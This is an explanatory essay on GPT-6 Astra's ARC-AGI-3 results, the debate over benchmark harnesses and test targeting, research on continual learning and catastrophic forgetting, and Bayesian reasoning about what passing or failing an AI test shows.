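ARC Prize originally wanted models to be tested with as little surrounding software, or harness, as possible. It argued that a true AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding", and that a score achieved with a harness built for these games partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

It had evidence for the second point. Researchers built harnesses using only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on all 25. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model still got 0% on bp35. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a "harness" that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

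Outside teams kept building better harnesses anyway. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They used existing Claude models without retraining them. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result, which raises the average. Their score of about 99% is good evidence that the models could reason about these games when someone organized the work for them.

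OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. That limit leaves room for at most 42 pictures of the game, since each has 4,096 cells, but a single late level can take a person 50 moves.

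The researchers changed two settings. The first keeps Sol's private reasoning, and the second, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, and thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. In September ARC Prize decided to publish results for both harnesses.

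### Which set-up is fair to compare with a person

The people tested in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who forgot their reasoning after every key press and had to rely on their notes would probably do much worse. ARC Prize didn't test people that way, so the adapter is the better basis for comparing a model with the human players. It gives the model a kind of memory that people already have, without giving it any hints.

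There is also a case for the standard harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The instructions tell the model that its reply will carry over, and a clever person with severe memory loss would take careful notes. But the harness then tests whether the model can cope with an unusual handicap as well as whether it can learn a game.

Astra's results suggest that the handicap matters. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with low reasoning, even though more thinking should help. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

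The standard harness also isn't perfectly neutral between models, because its scores partly reflect how much each model relies on reasoning that the harness discards. Switching to the adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points and Claude Fable 5.2's by about 17. It also changed the leading model from Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Constantin (2026) went further in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She pointed out that many reports, including her own publication's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is correct, but her headline is too strong, because Astra played much better than Sol with or without the extra memory. With the same kind of memory, Sol scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's July experiment, and that was on the easier public games. Without it, in the standard harness, scores rose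 from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in under two months.

The choice of harness also matters less because 100% isn't an average human score. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but its estimate is consistent with ARC Prize's own data, in which 42% of attempts ended in a complete solution. The semi-private games are harder for people as well. So Astra probably outscored the average tester even in the standard harness, and with the adapter it did better than the typical successful tester.

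### What Astra can do, and how it compares with people

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even after they could finish the games.

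Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It reduced each game to a compact description of the objects, rules and plan, in a shorthand it invented as it went along. In a game with adjustable rods, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each pair stands for a colour. In spring, models had noticed such effects but had not turned them into a plan.

However, counting moves favours a patient player. The human testers earned $5 for finishing a game, however many moves they took, and a typical attempt lasted seven or eight minutes. For a person, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. A model can think for a long time before each move without lowering its score. So it isn't certain that Astra learns more from each observation than people could if they were trying to save moves.

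Astra was also a far more expensive way to get a game solved than paying a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus. Astra's price doesn't affect its score and may fall.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The same move in the same situation always has the same result. Players can be sure that every level has a solution, and they find out at once when they win. By contrast, the biologist in Patel's story works with slides that vary from lab to lab. Nobody tells her when she has got one right, and some of her questions may have no answer.

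The results are therefore strong evidence that AI can learn quickly in small worlds with fixed rules and a clear goal. Chollet and colleagues claim that AI reasoning is reliable only where a model already has knowledge of the field and can check its answers. The games meet the second condition, because it is clear when a level has been won. But a model should have little knowledge of an unpublished game, so Astra's success suggests that the first condition isn't necessary, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games.

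### Whether companies prepared for the test

ARC Prize wanted its official scores to cover only systems that hadn't been specially prepared for the test. A developer could prepare a system by training it on the games in the test or building a harness for them, which is why ARC Prize ignores scores on the public set. A developer could also train it on many similar games, and ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI had done this.

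Making lookalikes is no longer difficult. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games for ARC Prize's game engine, and the researchers kept 25 of them for their test. If a small research project can have AI write two dozen games, a large company could produce thousands. Kimi, a Chinese model, solved 28% of the levels in both the new games and the public ones in one run, and 27% of the new and 33% of the public in another. It therefore can't have gained much from the public games being online. This comparison can't rule out gains from training on lookalikes, which would help with both sets, and it isn't evidence about Astra.

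The competition suggests that a modest model can score in the seventies with a lot of human preparation. Contestants could spend months designing systems for exactly this kind of game, and the best of them scored 72.56% on hidden games using models much smaller than Astra. The rules of those games were new to the systems, but the format and general approach were familiar.

This seems unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement, though. The private games rely on many mechanics that the public ones don't have, so a developer making lookalikes would have had to guess those mechanics. Leading models also improved sharply at other things in the same months, including research mathematics. Even the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended, although writing about the first Slay the Spire probably helped.

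So nobody outside OpenAI can say how new the domain was to Astra. If Astra had practised on thousands of small grid games, its score would still show that it can learn the rules of another, which the models of spring 2026 could not do. But the score would be weaker evidence of how Astra would do on unfamiliar tasks unlike grid games.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will be about what the organizers call the invention gap, tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was looking at how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

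This may be hard to reconcile with the rule behind the first three tests, that ordinary people can do every task. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Most people never come up with an important new idea, so a test that demanded one would measure AI against unusually inventive people. To keep to Chollet's standard, the designers will need tasks that call for small inventions an untrained person can manage in an afternoon at a test centre.

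## Whether learning has to last: the dispute over continual learning

GPT-6 Astra learned 55 unfamiliar games in September, helped by software that kept its earlier reasoning between moves, but its weights did not change. If it played one of those games again in a new session, without notes, it would have to work out the rules from scratch. Most people who had finished the game would remember how it worked the next day.

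Someone with no long-term memory could learn a card game in an afternoon, and it would be odd to say they hadn't learned it. But they would make a poor accountant, because they would have to get to know every client again each morning. So people who agree about what Astra did can still disagree about whether AI can learn in a new domain. Much of that disagreement is about continual learning, which means continuing to learn after release and keeping what was learned.

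### Why networks forget

The obvious way to make learning last is to change a network's weights, but that can cause catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first noticed in very small networks more than 35 years ago. A network uses the same weights for all its tasks. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that training on a new task moves those weights in whatever direction reduces errors on that task, with nothing to protect performance on the old one.

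A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the first task, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. In the second, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the correct output is 0.

1. After training on the first task, both weights are 1, so the model correctly answers 2.
2. On the second task its answer is just w₁. Training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and can't affect the error.
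3. When the first task comes back, the model answers 0 + 1 = 1, which is wrong.

Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, so the model had the capacity for both, but training on the second task alone did not favor that combination.

There are three usual remedies:

- **Replay** mixes old examples into the new training. In this case, it would move the weights to 0 and 2. But developers have to store the old examples and keep training on them, which gets more expensive as the tasks pile up.
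- **Penalties on weight change** make it costly to move weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty on moving w₁ is as strong as the pressure to get the second task right, w₁ stops halfway, at 0.5. The model then answers 1.5 instead of 2 on the first task and 0.5 instead of 0 on the second.
- **Added parameters** leave the old weights fixed and train new ones. An extra weight of −1 on x₁, used only for the second task, would solve both. But something has to know when to switch it on.

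Low-rank adaptation, a popular version of the last remedy, adds a small set of trainable weights to a large frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work for small changes, but turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take a great many of them.

The halfway result from the penalty illustrates the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which making a system easier to change helps it learn but also makes it forget more. Newer methods try to increase learning while reducing forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trained a single model on three skills, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, the earlier skills got worse as soon as training moved on. The model kept them with self-distillation, in which it answers with a worked example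 in front of it, then trains itself to answer the same way without the example.

Ordinary fine-tuning may not be as bad as that comparison suggests. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) reports that models lose far less of their old abilities when researchers choose the fine-tuning settings with those abilities in mind. The study covered nine abilities, including coding, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

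### Remembering without changing the weights

Developers can avoid most of this trouble by leaving the weights alone and storing what the system learns somewhere else. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three kinds of continual learning by what changes:

| What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text in front of the model | until the session ends | working out a game's rules while playing |
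| An outside store | across sessions | a chatbot's saved notes about a user |
| The system's own parameters, such as its weights | across sessions | retraining on last week's work |

A model's context window is the text it can take in at once. By early 2026 several models had windows of one or two million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An outside store can be much bigger, because software retrieves only the passages that seem relevant and puts them in the window.

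Products already use both, but a note helps only if the model can tell when it is relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes giving models an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The author thinks newer models are getting better at this and expects notes and memory to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

### Patel's saxophone

Patel doubts that notes can ever replace practice. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for podcast production tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, but it bothered him more that they did not improve, while his human editors kept noticing small things and getting better.

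He compared using a language model to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and the teacher sends her away at her first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions. No student will learn to play this way, however many try.

The comparison works well for skills that people can't put into words, but less well for things like the rules on business expenses. Patel partly allows for this, since he expects written summaries to work better in programming, which is mostly text. But even there, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reasons for them.

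In the essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, gave the same odds of this happening by the end of 2028, arguing that AI would speed up the research.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the saxophone comparison. In a comment on the essay, he suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, does roughly the same thing. He thought AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree. If he is right, steady improvement could close the gap without a new idea. Greenblatt also thought that something else, such as confusion, limited AI on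 most useful tasks.

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Sutskever put it a bit differently on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said a human is not an AGI, if AGI means a finished mind that can already do everything, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and "rely on continual learning". He imagines superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

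That is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Sutskever also said that a lot depends on understanding why people generalize so much more reliably than models. A model that never forgot anything but learned badly would therefore not be what he is looking for.

### Amodei's answer and Douglas's prediction

Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In his 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he doubted that AI companies need it. He argued that training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that the model can pick up the rest from its context window. He thought these two kinds of learning might be enough for his "country of geniuses", and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning as well within a year or two.

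His example was programming. A new engineer may take six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can simply read it. Patel replied that code is unusual because much of what an engineer needs is already written down in it. An editor's sense of what an audience likes isn't written down anywhere. Amodei thought an AI could work it out from past interviews, the history of edits and people's reactions online, and ask the staff about the rest.

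This would also require a very long context window. Amodei pointed out that a million words would take a person days or weeks to read, or about 67 hours at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, so that much reading would be more than 15 million words, not counting video. Patel noted that context windows had grown quickly until 2023 and much more slowly since, and that models tend to perform worse with very long ones. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research problem. He thought it about 50% likely that within one to three years an AI would be as good as an editor with six months on the job.

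Transformer quotes a bolder prediction from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". With less than four weeks of the year left, that looks wrong if he meant that leading models would keep learning by changing their weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), a paper from mid-November, still describes the normal language model as "trained once and frozen".

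Liu's own experiment is a step away from that. Liu gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model then worked out why it was failing and edited the weights directly, without the usual training. Its accuracy on problems it hadn't seen rose by 6.6 percentage points and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edits or made edits that broke them.

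This is real learning that lasts, but it depended on graded answers, which Patel's editors don't have. The model tried each edit on practice problems and submitted only the edits that worked.

Some companies do update their models' weights after release. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has retrained its Composer model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. But the company runs the retraining, and success is easier to judge in programming than in most other work. Patel had predicted that a "broken early version" of continual learning would appear well before the real thing, and Cursor's updates and Liu's experiment both fit that description. Douglas could answer that notes and long contexts are already satisfying, and nobody can show that he is wrong because he didn't say what would satisfy him.

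### Whether researchers worked on the wrong problem

Most research on continual learning has been about forgetting. Andrew Lampinen, who studies learning in people and machines, thinks this was a mistake. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he argues that large models have made forgetting much less serious. Companies train a language model in several very different stages, from predicting internet text to reinforcement learning. If each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before, the finished model wouldn't work.

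Earlier researchers mostly trained small networks, some with only a few layers, on many tasks. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and broad prior training reduces forgetting further. Lampinen adds that a network can often relearn an old task quickly. Much of the knowledge remains, and the damage is mainly in the last layers, which turn that knowledge into answers.

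Transformer, by contrast, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Both could be true, since a large model has more abilities to lose. Lampinen's argument about training stages shows only that forgetting is manageable when engineers plan the stages carefully, and nobody would plan them for a model that learned from whatever its users gave it.

Others had already complained about the field's choice of problems. In 2022 the computer scientist Christopher Kanan said in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* that "we can't just have everybody do the same toy problem forever". In a later report on a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues called for tests closer to real use, such as adapting to one person over time.

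Lampinen sees the real problem as cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they learn an entirely new field less efficiently than one would expect from so much training. There is also no general method for carrying what a model learns in one session into later ones.

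He sees two ways forward. Developers might combine existing techniques, so that a system writes notes, looks them up when needed and gradually trains the useful ones into its weights. Or they may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in a session and what it learns in training, since brains have no such boundary. He also grants Amodei's main point, that a model can reach new insights in a field even if a person would have learned the field more efficiently.

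### Eight methods on four kinds of change

Continual learning would be much easier for engineers if one method worked for everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods under the same rules, including rewriting the model's instructions, fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning, and compressing long texts. All eight started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

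The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks, one per stage, and tested it on all of them after each stage. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own stage and the end of the series. If a model drops from 60 to 45 on the first task and from 70 to 65 on the second, its backward transfer is the average of −15 and −5, or −10, which means it has been forgetting. Forward transfer, which is closer to what Lampinen cares about, is how much earlier stages improve the score on a task before the model has trained on it.

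The study's first series had three unrelated tasks: software tool use, questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, improved the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only SDFT, a form of self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The next series reversed that result. The researchers tested whether the model could learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without damaging its knowledge of those that hadn't. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, did best at learning new facts without harming the unchanged ones, though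 its average gain was only 1.6 points.

The researchers call SDFT's failure "catastrophic memorizing". In their version of the method, the model learns partly by imitating an earlier version of itself. This helps it keep a skill, but also preserves the outdated facts that the earlier version learned. In the original method, the model imitates the outputs it produces when shown the right answer, so that method might have done better.

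In the third series, the model had to predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report, training on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. GRPO got worse, probably because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good one. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%, but by the end of the series there were hardly any future years left for testing.

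In the last test, which came closest to office work, an agent carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying it to an email. Keeping a written playbook of lessons raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B couldn't finish any chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. This gain is less relevant to Patel's complaint because the model was copying the stronger agent, not learning from its own mistakes.

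The study concludes that continual learning is "not a single capability", because different kinds of change call for different kinds of updating. The evidence for this is good for these methods, but they could easily rank differently in a large model that reasons before it answers, as the researchers acknowledge. The result also doesn't rule out a single method that both keeps old skills and corrects outdated beliefs, since people do both.

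### How much has to last

The easiest definition to apply is yes-or-no, and it counts any system as a continual learner if experience after release changes it in a lasting way. A coding agent that writes itself a note on Monday and reads it on Friday would pass. By that standard, AI had continual learning before Douglas made his prediction. It is more informative to ask how well a system learns, including how much it gains from each experience and how much it forgets.

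A more demanding standard is that after six months at a job, the system should do it better than it did on the first day. This is roughly what Patel wants from a video editor. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a human-level learner would also have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Current methods mostly rely on people to do both.

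Requiring a system to forget nothing would be unreasonable, because people forget too. Transformer's reporter passed calculus twelve years ago and expects to fail it badly today. But people usually lose a skill slowly, through lack of use, and an afternoon spent on biology doesn't make them lose their grasp of finance.

Forgetting can be useful. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue that in a changing world, trying to retain everything can slow a system's adaptation to the present. The Wikipedia results are a small example, since the method best at keeping skills was among the worst at correcting facts. A test that penalizes only forgetting can therefore favour a system that adapts poorly.

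### Testing a system that keeps changing

An ordinary benchmark can't detect continual learning because it tests a system only once. Suppose one system scores 80 on its first day and 80 six months later, while another goes from 50 to 75. The first scores higher both times, but only the second has learned anything. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates a system's starting ability from its improvement, then checks whether the improvement survives when the environment changes.

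Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to track how a system changes over time. Two copies of a model that learn from different users will gradually become different systems, so a score from the day of release may no longer apply to either. They propose putting copies through many simulated histories before release to see what each becomes, and then forecasting how the released copies will change.

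Some of those changes will be unwelcome. In one case they mention, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it talk more about goblins. They admit that long-range forecasts may be impossible, as they are for some physical systems. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, notes that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change.

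### What would change each side's mind

Patel and Amodei both want continual learning to work in practice, but they would measure it differently. Suppose a human editor and an AI work for the same client for six months and get the same feedback, and the client rates their edits each month without knowing who made them. If the AI improved as much as the person, Patel should accept that his problem was solved, even if the AI relied entirely on notes. If the AI had complete records and a long enough context window but stopped improving after a week, and the person overtook it, Amodei should accept that his two kinds of learning aren't enough.

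Amodei and Patel might still disagree about an AI that was better than the person from the first day but never improved. Amodei would have a system that can do the job, and the client would probably keep it. Patel could say that it hadn't learned anything and wouldn't be able to adapt when the client's taste changed.

Lampinen is closer to asking for a known method. He would need to see a model learn its hundredth related subject from far fewer examples than its first, and keep that advantage in a new session. High scores on forgetting tests wouldn't show that. Sutskever's example of a 15-year-old requires a similar experiment with whole professions. A model would count if it started out ignorant of medicine and learned it as reliably as a good student, but not if it had already been trained as a doctor.

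## How much a pass or a failure should change one's mind

People who follow AI tests often say that failing one proves a system isn't generally intelligent, while passing proves very little. In 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test, Bouchard argued that solving the test wouldn't make a system AGI, but that "failure to solve it means a system isn't AGI". François Chollet made a milder claim about the older ARC-AGI-1. In a January 2025 post that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that failing it showed a "near-total inability to adapt", while passing showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning at least some ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

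This is sometimes sound reasoning, though it can seem like a way of never losing the argument. It holds only within limits, which we can find with simple arithmetic.

### Counting passes and failures

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a test is meant to detect some ability, such as learning an unfamiliar game, and someone thinks beforehand that there is a 30% chance a system has it. Systems with the ability pass 95% of the time. Systems without it pass 20% of the time, thanks to memorized answers or a shortcut. Out of 1,000 such systems, the results would be:

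| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Lacks the ability | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| **Total** | **425** | **575** | **1,000** |

Of the 425 systems that pass, 285 have the ability, so a pass raises the probability from 30% to 67%. Of the 575 that fail, only 15 have it, so a failure lowers the probability to about 3%. As a formula, with the bar meaning "given",

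P(ability | pass) = P(pass | ability) × P(ability) / P(pass) = 0.95 × 0.30 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

Here, a failure makes it nearly certain that the system lacks the ability, while a pass still leaves a one-in-three chance that the ability is missing. This is because a system without the ability is more likely to pass than a system with it is to fail.

Targeting makes a pass even weaker evidence. Suppose developers train their systems on tasks that resemble the test, and this raises the pass rate of systems without the ability from 20% to 60%. Then 420 of those 700 systems pass. Only 285 of the 705 systems that pass have the ability, so a pass now raises the probability only to 40%. Someone who suspects heavy targeting is right to give a high score little weight, but they should be able to say why they suspect it.

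The argument that failures are decisive depends just as much on the 95% chance that a system with the ability passes. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 physics answers that graders had marked wrong. Only 12 were real physics errors. Most of the problems were in the tests, which had flaws such as ambiguous definitions and incorrect reference answers. Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, and after the researchers fixed the questions, scores rose as high as 94%. If flaws like these meant that a system with the ability passed only half the time, a failure would only lower the probability from 30% to 21%.

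Bouchard's post had a similar problem. It presented another OpenAI model's inability to play hangman as a sign that AGI was far off. In Bouchard's game, the model wrote that there was no B in "butterfly". A reader then tried the game and reported that it went fine. A couple of games each are too few to show how often the model fails. A model that plays properly half the time has some ability, even though it is unreliable.

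### Why a pass has to count for something

The probability a person assigns before a test should equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Writers on rationality call this conservation of expected evidence. In the example, 42.5% × 67% + 57.5% × 2.6% = 30%. If a failure would lower the probability, a pass must raise it, because otherwise the average would be below 30%.

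The rise can be small only if a pass was likely. Take a sceptic who is 95% sure that a system will fail, and who would lower their probability from 30% to 28% if it did. If the system passes, the sceptic must raise it to 68%. Anyone who says beforehand that today's models will certainly fail a test, and afterwards that passing it means nothing, has broken this rule. The exception is someone who learned something else in between, for example that the company had trained on thousands of similar questions.

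People also talk past each other because they use the same result to judge different claims. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is very strong evidence that Astra can learn small, unfamiliar games when it keeps its earlier reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that Astra is AGI. Suppose someone gave Astra a 1% chance of being AGI before the test, and thought that an AGI would certainly pass and that any other system had a 20% chance of passing. A pass would raise their estimate to about 5%, which is a large relative increase but still leaves AGI very unlikely.

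ARC Prize could consistently call the result a milestone and deny that Astra is AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business research firm Forrester, took the same result as a sign that AGI had arrived. But Forrester's first stage of AGI requires a system only to act effectively within one domain under close supervision, so the two organizations disagree mainly about what "AGI" means.

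When a system passes a hard test, a forecaster should raise the probability that it can learn anything a person can. Some defenders of the one-sided view appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a general theory but never prove it. His argument applies to this claim, since one clear failure would refute it, but a forecaster still needs to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

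Several passes can add up to a strong case if the tests are independent. In the original example, a second pass on an independent test would raise the probability from 67% to 91%. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same kind of puzzle, so whatever helped a system pass one without having the ability would probably help it pass the other, and the second pass would add less evidence.

### The AI effect and moving goalposts

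The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Critics call this moving the goalposts, and often cite Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of language models, as an example. Marcus published lists of questions that early GPT models got wrong. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that later models soon got most of them right. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

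Developers can fix a critic's examples of a model's mistakes without fixing what caused them. But if the cause remains, it should keep producing new mistakes. If critics have to look harder each year to find a question that ordinary people can answer and the best model can't, that is evidence that the problem is shrinking.

People can also have an honest reason to move the goalposts, as Patel did when Gemini 3 turned out to be unable to automate half of all knowledge work. Refusing to move them can be a mistake too. On the day of Astra's results, a Hacker News commenter called intenex was ready to call it AGI and asked doubters what was still missing. One person replied that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, had been their benchmark all their life, mostly because they had thought no machine could pass. Language models had since passed it, so this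 person wouldn't "start moving goalposts now". Such consistency is admirable, but it doesn't help if the Turing test was a poor measure all along.

When someone drops a test after a machine passes it, it can be hard to tell whether they dropped it because it was a bad measure or because the machine passed. It would help to have a dated statement, written before the result, of which ability the test is meant to measure and what else a system with that ability should be able to do. The complaint about the test should also rest on evidence other than the high score. For example, scores might fall on a new version of the test, as they did for photographs, or a system that plainly lacks the ability might also pass.

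When someone rejects a test after a system passes it, their treatment of earlier failures is the most revealing part of their record. If the test never measured the ability, neither passing nor failing it showed much. For example, a critic who stopped trusting ARC-AGI-1 after o3's high score should also stop citing GPT-3's 0% as proof that language models can't reason.

ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so its statement in September was not a retreat. But it had not said which result would be proof. Chollet's criterion, that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, has stayed the same while the tests changed, but he hasn't said how long people must fail to invent such a task before the criterion is met.

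### Predictions and what happened

A dated forecast is harder to reinterpret than a reaction to a score. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Chollet expected leading models to master it "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". After Astra's result, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated, according to posts of his that commenters quoted in the thread under intenex.

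Chollet's condition about targeting makes this missed forecast hard to judge, because only OpenAI knows whether it trained Astra on similar games. The forecast was reasonable if it did, but otherwise Chollet underestimated how fast AI was improving.

ARC Prize was more clearly wrong to expect that people would keep needing fewer moves than AI systems. If AI systems had still needed more moves, ARC Prize would surely have cited that as evidence of a remaining gap in learning, so the fact that they didn't has to count as evidence that the gap has narrowed. To its credit, ARC Prize published the failed expectation along with the result.

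In 2025 Chollet also shortened his forecast of AGI from about ten years away to about five, after reasoning models had begun to adapt to some unfamiliar problems. In January of that year he had written that one learns "rather little" from a system passing ARC-AGI-1 about how close it is to human intelligence. These views are compatible because a system can be far from human level and still show that an approach people thought was stuck has started to work.

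A forecast can also fail just because its date was too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, includes a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI o-series model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The list correctly marks this false. But OpenAI solved one of these problems in September 2026, so anyone who concluded from the failed forecast that such problems were out of reach would have been proved wrong within nine months.

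### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-known attempt to fix the goalposts in advance is a bet. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They described four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of what the most capable people can do:

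| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Most capable people | write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

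If AI manages eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. Using a separate system for each task doesn't count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved was "approximately zero". The next day, much of the field was discussing ARC Prize's results for Astra. In a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra impressive and hoped someone would try it on the ten tasks, but said that as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them.

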